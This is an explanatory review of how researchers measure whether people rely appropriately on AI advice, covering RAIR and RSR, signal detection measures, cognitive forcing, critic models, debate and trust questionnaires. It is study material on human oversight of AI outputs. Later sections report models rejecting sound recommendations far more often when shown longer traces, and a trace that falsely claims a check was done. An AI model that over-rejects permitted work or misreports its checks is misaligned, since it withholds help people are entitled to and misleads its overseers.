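Schemmer and colleagues tested their scores on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. Half the participants also saw which words had influenced the system. The system was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half.

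| | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Answer and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlighted words raised RAIR, though only just significantly (p = 0.05), and the small fall in RSR could easily be chance. People without explanations switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time, so they mostly stuck to their first answers whatever the system said. Schemmer and colleagues took this group's RSR of 71.9% as a sign that they were good at recognizing wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest they were not. With the highlighted words, the rates were 39% and 31%, a wider but still small gap.

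Other explanations have had mixed effects. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only showed which features mattered, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. A single overall score would have hidden this trade-off, although the estimates are very imprecise (RSR fell by between 1.0% and 24.6%).

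*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised overall "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

### One case, three labels

Researchers don't all mean the same thing by over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found three views of it. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, which asks only whether the person's final answer follows right advice and departs from wrong advice. Another ten took Schemmer and colleagues' approach, the appropriateness view. Two took the dominance view, which asks whether the technology's influence did good or harm. The table applies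 all three to the physician's 100 cases:

| First answer, advice, final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0 | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
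| Wrong, right, right | 15 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 3 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | 7 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, right, wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right, right, right | 60 | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

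The strangest label is "beneficial over-reliance", used for the 15 cases in which she avoided a mistake by following the model's advice. "Over-reliance" here seems to mean that she moved towards the model's answer, whether or not that was wise.

The first row matters more in practice. If she and the model both missed a clot, the case counts as over-reliance on the traditional view but is excluded on the appropriateness view. Her over-reliance rate therefore depends on the definition. On the traditional view it is 53%, because she accepted 8 of 15 pieces of wrong advice. On the appropriateness view it is 30%, because she gave up 3 of 10 correct answers. An appendix to the review uses a third formula, which divides the 3 by all 35 disagreements and gives 9%. (The same appendix misprints RSR and weight of advice, so it isn't a safe source for formulas.) A study should report the number of cases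 in each row so that readers can calculate whichever rate they want.

On a yes-or-no question, the cases that the traditional view calls "appropriate" are the ones she gets right in the end. They add up to 82, the same as her accuracy, so a hospital that knows her accuracy learns nothing more from an overall rate of appropriate reliance.

The 22 studies are also weak evidence of how professionals behave. Twenty used novices, mostly online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Twenty used a protocol with two or more steps.

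### Is the first answer really her own?

The two-step protocol may change what the physician does next by making her commit to an answer. She may defend a diagnosis she has already written down, or look at the patient more carefully because she has to write one. Either way, her RAIR and RSR measure her reliance when she answers first, and she may behave quite differently if the hospital's software shows "pneumonia" as soon as she opens the record. In Xu and colleagues' study, for example, primary care physicians deferred more to an AI with written explanations when they saw its answer first.

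One solution is to add a group that sees the advice immediately, as physicians would on the ward, and another that never sees it. Researchers can't calculate an RAIR for each physician from these groups, but comparing them shows how much the advice changes the answers on the same cases.

Repeated use of an AI can also affect the answers people give before they see its advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, both before and after seeing an AI's advice. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data, and the other on data with too many dengue cases (class imbalance), which made it lean towards dengue.

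People often give too little weight to how common a disease is, a bias called base-rate neglect. Suppose 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, it finds 8 of the 10 cancers but also raises 99 false alarms. Only about 7% of the women with a positive result therefore have cancer, but many people, including physicians, guess far higher.

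The unbalanced AI made it harder for people to rely on the advice appropriately, and its bias and their base-rate neglect reinforced each other. With balanced data, people's reliance improved over time. Von Felten and colleagues also noticed that using the AI could shift people's answers before they saw its advice on the next case. They added this analysis after registering their plan, so the finding needs confirming, and the participants were lay people. It is still a serious problem for the two-step protocol, because after 200 cases a physician's "unaided" answer may already reflect the model's biases. If she has picked up its mistakes, her agreement with it will look independent.

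It would be safer to measure her unaided accuracy before she first uses the model, and to report results separately for each disease, since the model's mistakes may be concentrated in a few diseases.

### The missing cases

In the 100-case example, RAIR and RSR exclude the 65 cases in which the physician and the model agreed from the start. The five in which both were wrong may be the most dangerous, since nothing prompts the physician to look again. Schemmer and colleagues have a good reason for leaving the 65 cases out of a measure of reliance, but an evaluation of oversight has to count them.

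Which cases remain depends on the person's skill. A lung specialist will seldom be wrong when the model is right, and the cases she does get wrong are probably hard. A novice will get easy cases wrong too. If the specialist has a lower RAIR than the novice, it may only be because her 10 remaining cases were harder than his 40.

RSR becomes very noisy when the model rarely makes mistakes, because it counts only the cases where the model is wrong and she would have been right. If the model were right about 97 patients in 100 and she would have been right about 2 of the other 3, her RSR could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Even with 10 such cases, an RSR of 7 out of 10 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 89%. Collecting 100 such cases would take about 5,000 patients.

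Planting errors or choosing cases the model gets wrong provides enough wrong advice to study. But if half the advice is wrong, as it was with the hotel reviews, people may become more suspicious than they would be on a hospital ward. The overall results also depend on how often the advice is wrong, as they did with the written explanations for melanoma.

### What counts as accepting four paragraphs?

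All these scores are based on the assumption that the advice is a single answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes this explicit by reducing each task, even a multiple-choice one, to a choice between the person's recommendation and the AI's. That choice doesn't fit a physician who reads four paragraphs written by an AI, corrects one sentence and signs the rest.

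Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point to two further problems. People can agree with a model's argument but not with its conclusion, and a long conversation may have no clear point at which the model gives advice. They suggest alternatives, including recording which parts of an output people accept, planting errors, and tracking whether people check sources.

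Another suggested measure is *edit distance*, the amount of text that changes between the model's draft and the final version. It is easy to calculate but can mislead. Deleting the first word of "no recent surgery" reverses the meaning but hardly changes the text. Polishing the style of a paragraph may change 200 characters without correcting any errors.

Scoring one claim at a time is more promising, and it can keep the two-step protocol. The physician first makes her own notes on the record. She then reads the model's summary and writes a final note. The researchers compare all three on a list of facts that they drew up from the record beforehand:

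| The model's summary | Correct? | Her first notes | Her final note | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen has fallen | Yes | Oxygen is steady | Oxygen has fallen | Correct AI reliance |
| Fever began three days ago | Yes | Fever began yesterday | Fever began yesterday | Under-reliance |
| No recent surgery | No | Knee surgery two weeks ago | Knee surgery two weeks ago | Correct self-reliance |
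| No allergies | No | Allergic to penicillin | No allergies | Over-reliance |
| No mention of the calf | No | Swollen calf | No mention of the calf | Over-reliance |

Her RAIR here is 1 out of 2 and her RSR is 1 out of 3. A log would record only that she accepted the summary with edits. As with test questions, the list has to come from the record, or the last row would be missing. Counting an omission as wrong advice stretches the term, but an overseer should avoid dropping a finding because the model left it out.

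Researchers using this method have to decide in advance what counts as one claim, since splitting a sentence in two can change the score. They also have to mark which claims matter, because an error about an allergy can kill the patient, while an error about the date of a fever probably won't. The analysis has to group the claims by physician and by case, because 20 claims from one summary are not independent tests. A tired physician, for example, may miss several errors for the same reason.

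For tasks with no agreed truth, such as career advice, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome, so someone who relied on the model and didn't get the result they wanted would have over-relied on it. This rule is a poor fit for medicine, because patients can get worse even after good advice or recover despite bad advice.

### Making people think before they accept

If answering first makes people more careful, a hospital could use it as a safeguard as well as a measurement. Answering first is an example of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people stop and think before they can go on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

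In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three kinds of cognitive forcing. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three kinds of forcing had similar effects, so the table combines them:

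| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% without making the task feel harder, although people rated the system as more complex (2.95, compared with 2.64). Difficulty was measured with a single rating rather than a full workload questionnaire. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people with no AI still did much better, so forcing closed less than half of the gap between people with AI and people without it.

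Forcing helped a lot when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed, so it must have hurt when the AI was right, by roughly 5 points according to the table. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from people following the AI less often in general. This may still be worthwhile if wrong advice does more damage than right advice does good. Forcing had no significant effect on over-reliance in the full task, where people also had to choose the replacement ingredient (26%, compared with 30%).

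Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer text. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and the draft it wrote from that plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to say what would happen if a key step failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

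People prompted to look for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and workload did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.39). According to the paper's abstract, this prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load". But its advantage was statistically significant only over the prompt about a failing step, not over having no prompt, which is the comparison a hospital or software company would care about.

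In a second analysis in the paper, which adjusted for the task and for differences between people, the odds of giving accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high with the assumptions prompt as in the control group. Someone with a 60% chance of being right without the prompt would have about a 40% chance with it. In the unadjusted results, however, the assumptions group was the most accurate. The paper does not convincingly explain this reversal, and until someone does, the experiment is not good evidence that the prompt works.

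Any real effect may have been hard to see because everyone, including the control group, had to rate how ready the draft was before the prompts appeared. The prompts may also have focused people on the wrong thing. Looking for assumptions makes people think about the plan, whereas those who answered first in the meal experiment had to study the photograph itself. For the physician, the equivalent would be a question that makes her look at the patient again, such as which findings pneumonia doesn't explain, but neither experiment tested that kind of question.

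## Does the output help people tell right from wrong, or only change how suspicious they are?

Cognitive forcing in the meal experiment made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, and probably fewer right ones too. An overseer who catches more errors may have become better at spotting them, or may be rejecting more outputs, right and wrong alike. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 textbook, provides separate measures of the ability to tell right from wrong and the overall tendency to reject.

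Suppose a hospital tests two displays for a model's diagnoses. Display A shows the diagnosis and the findings behind it. Display B shows the same text under a red banner warning that the model makes mistakes. Researchers plant errors in some of the diagnoses. With display A, physicians reject 80% of the faulty diagnoses (hits) and 20% of the sound ones (false alarms). With display B, they reject 93% of the faulty ones and 42% of the sound ones.

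### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that every output leaves the physician with an impression of how suspicious it looks. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but some sound ones look bad and some faulty ones look fine. Her impressions therefore form two overlapping bell curves, and she rejects whatever looks more suspicious than her threshold. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, sensitivity (d′) is how far apart the two curves are, counted in standard deviations, and the criterion (c) is how far her threshold lies from the point halfway between them:

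d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

| | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Display B | 1.48 | −0.20 | 1.68 | −0.64 |

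A negative c means a person rejects readily, and a positive c means they are reluctant to reject. The banner made physicians stricter but no better at telling which diagnoses were wrong.

Two people can differ both in how well they tell faulty suggestions from sound ones (d′) and in how reluctant they are to reject suggestions (c). The physician who rejected 15 of 20 faulty suggestions and 8 of 80 sound ones has a d′ of 1.96 and a c of 0.30. Her nervous colleague, who rejected 18 of the faulty suggestions and 40 of the sound ones, has a d′ of 1.28 and a c of −0.64.

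The formulas break down if someone catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. The usual correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applied to people trying to spot AI teammates, is:

corrected hit rate = (hits + 0.5) ÷ (faulty outputs + 1)

corrected false-alarm rate = (false alarms + 0.5) ÷ (sound outputs + 1)

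If the physician catches all 20 planted errors, her corrected hit rate is 20.5 ÷ 21 = 97.6%, which has a z of 1.98. If she caught all the errors in a test with only 5, the rate would be 5.5 ÷ 6 = 91.7%, with a z of 1.38. A perfect score therefore gives a higher d′ in a longer test, so researchers shouldn't compare d′ values from perfect scores between studies of different lengths.

Estimates of d′ are also noisy. Even with 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs, display A's d′ would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 2.1, so a small study can't show that two displays have the same sensitivity. The formulas assume that both bell curves have the same spread, which may not be true of a language model's mistakes, since an invented allergy can be glaring while a missing mention of the calf is easy to overlook. Researchers can check this assumption by having physicians rate how suspicious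 each output looks, then calculating hits and false alarms at several thresholds.

The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) tested aids for spotting biased words. Highlighted examples of biased language raised both d′ and F1, a score that combines the share of biased words people found with the share of their marks that were right. A gauge showing the amount of bias raised only F1 significantly. F1 can rise just because people mark more words, so there is weaker evidence that the gauge helped them tell biased words from unbiased ones. It may still have helped, because that group's average d′ was also among the highest.

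### When is it worth being stricter?

Display B could still be the better choice if missed errors are much more harmful than false alarms. Suppose 10% of the model's diagnoses are faulty. In 1,000 diagnoses, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound:

| | Faulty diagnoses accepted | Sound diagnoses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Display A | 20 | 180 |
| Display B | 7 | 378 |

Display B prevents 13 misses but adds 198 false alarms, or about 15 for each miss prevented. It is worth using only if a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which might be true for a missed lung clot but wouldn't be for a misspelled street name.

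The answer depends heavily on how common errors are. If half the diagnoses were faulty, display B would prevent 65 misses and add 110 false alarms, so it would be worth using if a miss did at least 1.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. A study that plants errors in half its outputs can therefore make a stricter display look more useful than it would be in practice. The hospital should take the hit and false-alarm rates from the study but use its own error rate to calculate the overall harm.

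It is also possible to calculate how strict an overseer ought to be. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold depends on how common the thing she is looking for is, how sensitive she is, and the costs and benefits of her decisions. In terms of c, this comes to:

best c = ln[(sound outputs ÷ faulty outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

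With nine sound diagnoses for every faulty one and a d′ of 1.68, display A's c of 0 is ideal if a miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm. Display B's c of −0.64 is ideal if it costs about 26 times as much. (The costs here are relative to deciding correctly. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives correct decisions their own values.)

If a second system flags suspicious outputs, the physician needs two thresholds. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that she should reject flagged outputs more readily and unflagged ones less readily. Suppose the system flags 70 of the 100 faulty diagnoses and 90 of the 900 sound ones. About 44% of the flagged diagnoses are faulty, compared with under 4% of the others, so it makes sense to treat them differently. But she will then scrutinize the 30 unflagged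 faulty diagnoses less than she would have without the system. An evaluation should report d′ and c separately for flagged and unflagged outputs.

### How much does good judgment add?

When people answer before they see advice, their accuracy depends on what they do when they disagree with it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use this formula:

final accuracy = pH·pM + pH(1 − pM)(1 − b) + (1 − pH)·pM·a

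The person's unaided accuracy is pH, and the model's accuracy is pM. When she and the model disagree, a (RAIR) is how often she accepts right advice, and b (1 minus RSR) is how often she accepts wrong advice. The formula's first term covers cases where both are right, the second cases where she rightly keeps her answer, and the third cases where she rightly switches.

The physician who judged 100 patients for lung clots was right 70% of the time unaided, and the model was right 85% of the time. She accepted right advice in 60% of the disagreements where the model was right, and wrong advice in 30% of those where it was wrong:

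(0.70 × 0.85) + (0.70 × 0.15 × 0.70) + (0.30 × 0.85 × 0.60) = 0.822

This is very close to the 82% she actually achieved. The formula assumes that there are two possible answers, that she never changes her mind when the model agrees with her, and that her mistakes are independent of the model's. The last assumption is the least likely to hold, because a confusing record can mislead both of them.

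Berger and colleagues also treat accepting advice as a detection task, in which a "hit" is accepting right advice and a "false alarm" is accepting wrong advice. A negative c therefore means that someone accepts advice readily, whereas for an overseer looking for faults it means that they flag faults readily.

They compare taking advice with a procedure that keeps judgments separate. A person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the advice. For two people like the physician, the expected accuracy is:

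(0.70 × 0.85) + (0.70 × 0.15 × 0.70) + (0.30 × 0.85 × 0.70) = 0.847

That is better than the 82.2% she gets by taking advice, but no better than the model alone, and a second physician has to look at 36% of the cases.

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure using more than 41,000 decisions from 10 existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. They paired people who had judged the same case unaided and calculated what the procedure would have decided. In all 10 datasets, it was more accurate than taking advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall, though it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It also did better than advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons.

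| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Accepted the AI's right answer | Accepted the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the advice | 34% | 20% |
| Second person deciding without it | 71% | 53% |

The paper cites both poor discrimination and too little use of advice as causes. The averages in the table point mainly to too little use. The average d′ was about 0.43 for people who saw the advice and 0.48 for the second person, so the two were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The second person sided with the AI much more often, which helped because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

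This makes the procedure less attractive for oversight than its accuracy suggests. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did 11.9 points worse than people taking advice. Per 100 cases, it would accept about 8 more of the AI's right answers and nearly 3 more of its wrong ones. It would stop being the better choice if accepting a wrong answer were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. It is also hard to apply to four paragraphs of text, since two people and a model will not write the same four paragraphs.

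### Switching too rarely, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Hullman and colleagues split a person's losses in a similar way, but measure them by their effect on the final score. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, they compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, then picks the answer more likely to be right.

The physician and the model disagreed 35 times. The model was right in 25 of those cases, and she was right in 10. She switched 18 times, 15 times rightly and 3 times wrongly. If the records held enough information to settle every disagreement, the comparison would look like this:

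| | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always following the better of the two, here the model (baseline) | 85 |
| Choosing perfectly in every disagreement (benchmark) | 95 |
| Switching only 18 times, always rightly | 88 |
| What she achieved | 82 |

She loses 7 cases by switching too rarely (95 − 88), which the paper calls *reliance loss*. She loses another 6 by switching in the wrong cases (88 − 82), which it calls *discrimination loss*. The paper divides each by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 10, to get 0.7 and 0.6. Her colleague, who also switched 18 times but scored 68, has the same reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 20 cases. Telling him to trust the model more, or less, would not address his main problem.

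The benchmark also shows whether an experiment could have found that people and AI do better together. When Guo, Hullman and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people's own answers added so little to the AI's that even the ideal decision-maker barely beat the AI alone. No display could therefore have made the combination much better than the AI.

Explanations didn't help people in an experiment with questions from the American law school admission test, and the original researchers suspected this was because the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. A reanalysis found that people did rely on it more than was ideal, but that this explained very little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on.

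The exact size of that loss is uncertain because nobody knows how well an ideal decision-maker could have done. The main analysis assumes that the right answer to each case is fully knowable, so its estimate of the loss is an upper limit. The researchers report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

### Model-written critiques

One way to reduce discrimination loss is to give overseers a second model that looks for faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known early test, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on problems in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and described each one as if they had found it in a review.

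CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported bugs that didn't exist and flagged trivial matters. Longer critiques included more real problems but also more false ones, and the researchers could adjust this balance by changing the reward for each extra comment, which is much like moving a criterion.

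Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. With this help, they caught about as many bugs as the critic models did, reported fewer invented ones, and often deleted comments they disagreed with. This looks like a real improvement in telling right from wrong, since the contractors were filtering out some of the false complaints.

But both test sets consisted of code with known bugs, so the study doesn't show how often a critic would lead people to reject sound code. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′. The rate matters because most outputs are sound in ordinary use. If a critic raised one false complaint about each of the 900 sound diagnoses, a physician would have to check 900 false complaints while looking for the 100 faulty diagnoses.

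### Debate

A critic argues only against an output. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. The researchers hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe the early results, which were mixed, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In the first experiments, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In a later one, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

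The single adviser, or "consultant", is the usual comparison. Researchers typically assign it the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, so people who always follow it are right only 50% of the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant.

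Among people with mainstream views, about 15.5% of judgments changed from wrong to right under either method, but 22.9% changed from right to wrong with a consultant, compared with 8.6% after a debate. Debate therefore helped these people tell right from wrong better than a consultant did, since it corrected as many mistakes and caused far fewer. For skeptics, debate's advantage of 4.7 points was not significant.

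But a consultant that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate. If a real model were right about 80% of such claims, people could exceed the 70.1% accuracy reached with debate by believing everything the model wrote.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question a model whose initial answer was right for exactly three of the four. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting the model's initial answer every time would have given 75%.

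People who read both arguments did better when the model was wrong, but they also moved less towards its answer in general. On average, they raised the odds they gave its answer about threefold, compared with fivefold for the others, and there was no clear sign that the effect depended on whether the model was right. This looks more like a change in how suspicious people were (criterion) than in how well they told right from wrong (sensitivity). The evidence is limited because each person saw only one wrong initial answer.

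Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier, more hopeful experiment. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn did worse. Participants may have done well overall by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else. That strategy raises accuracy, but it will help less as models become more knowledgeable than the people checking them.

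Carro and colleagues ran the newest human experiments, with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. People chose between two statements, one true and one false, before and after reading the arguments. Being more suspicious of everything can't raise anyone's score on this test, because they still have to pick one of the two statements.

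Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultant group. The debate group's gain is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit. That group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be a return to normal. Its final score was about 9 points higher than the consultant group's, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

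Combining judgments also helped. Group votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate. Having people discuss the debate instead did not help (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), which fits Berger and colleagues' case for keeping judgments separate.

The effect of debate varied between model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate format that works with one judge therefore needs to be tested again with another, and tests with model judges can't replace tests with people.

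### Models that reject too much

Models also differ in how readily they reject recommendations. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject another system's restaurant recommendations. No human overseers took part. In one task, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The faulty recommendation was too expensive, and the models were shown a review complaining about an $80 meal.

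Some recommendations came with a *trace*, a written account of the steps the system had supposedly taken, and others had none. The trace was a four-step summary, a detailed check of each requirement, or a detailed check plus a claim that the system had confirmed one requirement again. In the faulty recommendations, that claim was false.

| Trace | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
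| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with an extra claim | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

(These figures are for reviews that did not name the restaurant they described.)

Longer traces made the models reject more sound recommendations but didn't make them accept more errors. The paper attributes the whole fall in accuracy to this shift in criterion, meaning how readily the models reject a recommendation. The effect varied a lot between models. One version of the open model Qwen went from rejecting 58% of sound recommendations to 96%, while two versions of Claude Opus changed much less.

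In about 60% of the false alarms, the stated reason was that a review couldn't be matched to a restaurant. When the researchers labeled the reviews, this reason disappeared and false alarms fell sharply. But three of the five models still rejected sound recommendations more often as the traces grew longer, sometimes because no review confirmed that a requirement was met.

The evidence that false alarms rose is convincing, but the evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker. The models judged about 285 faulty recommendations at each trace level in the table. They missed about four without a trace and none with a detailed one. If they had also missed four with the detailed trace, d′ at that level would have been about 1.9 instead of 2.66. When the hit rate is this close to 100%, a few cases can change whether sensitivity seems to rise or fall.

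Those four misses also largely determine the paper's estimate of when a detailed trace is worth having. If half the recommendations are faulty, the estimate is that a miss must be at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 10% were faulty, a miss would have to be about 135 times as harmful.

The errors were also easy to catch, because the review that exposed each one was always visible. Chen and colleagues point out that a trace might still hide an error when the evidence is harder to find. A long list of completed checks might also lead a tired physician to skip the evidence and reject too little.

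## How does one measure whether trust and confidence fit the evidence?

A physician who reads a long list of completed checks may become surer of the diagnosis, with or without good reason. To find out which, researchers need to measure three things that are easy to mix up: the model's confidence in its answer, the physician's estimate of how likely that answer is to be right, and her confidence in her own final decision.

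Suppose an overseer and a model work through 100 cases. The model's confidence in its answers averages 60%, and 60 of them are right. After reading the model's explanations, the overseer gives its answers a 90% chance of being right, on average. She corrects some of the mistakes and gets 75 cases right, but her confidence in her final decisions averages 95%.

| Quantity | Average | What it should match | Gap |
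|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answers | 60% | The model is right in 60 cases | 0 |
| Her estimate of the model's accuracy | 90% | The model is right in 60 cases | +30 points |
| Her confidence in her final decisions | 95% | She is right in 75 cases | +20 points |

The model is well calibrated here, so working on its calibration would not help. The overseer overrates the model, perhaps because its explanations don't convey its uncertainty. She also overrates herself, so she probably needs feedback on her decisions.

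### What trust questionnaires ask

Many studies measure none of these three quantities and instead ask about trust in general. The most widely used questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, asks about trust in automation. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust and seven express trust. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites, so researchers often reverse the distrust ratings (a 2 becomes a 6) and average all 12.

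Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The system worked well in one video and failed in the other. A single trust score fitted people's answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though still not well on one of the paper's criteria. The correlation between the two scores was strong, at −0.70, but well short of the −1 expected of perfect opposites. Some of the split between trust and distrust may come from the questionnaire's wording, since people often respond a little differently to negative statements.

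A single score can hide a difference that matters for oversight. Suppose the physician's trust ratings average 6 and her distrust ratings average 5, because she finds the model capable but stays wary of it. A colleague averages 4 for trust and 2.2 for distrust, because he has no strong feelings about it either way:

her score = (7 × 6 + 5 × (8 − 5)) ÷ 12 = 4.75

his score = (7 × 4 + 5 × (8 − 2.2)) ÷ 12 = 4.75

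She seems more likely to check the model's work, but the combined score is the same for both.

The failures in the videos were also blatant, such as the chatbot claiming that the sky is brown. Such a test can't show whether the questionnaire would distinguish a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time.

Newer questionnaires are specific to AI. The Trust in AI Scale (Choung and colleagues, 2023) has 11 statements and separates trust in a system's competence from "human-like" trust in its goodwill and integrity. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that people answered the statements within each part very consistently. But statements that mean much the same thing can easily produce consistent answers, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* criticizes the first four statements in Jian's questionnaire for this kind of repetition.

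*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, 2025) introduces a six-statement trust scale and tests it on 1,000 Americans. Extraverted people and people open to new experiences tended to score higher, and neurotic people lower. A trust score therefore partly reflects the rater's personality. If one hospital ward tries model A and another tries model B, a difference in trust may come from the staff rather than the models.

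### What a trust score predicts

People sometimes follow advice from systems they say they distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials despite having received feedback. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI shallow and bad at mathematics but relied on it heavily, apparently because asking an expert was socially harder.

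Ratings can also be more informative than behavior. When people in the first study got no feedback, their reliance on the assistant did not depend on how good it was, but their ratings still did to some extent. They had noticed something about its quality but had not acted on it.

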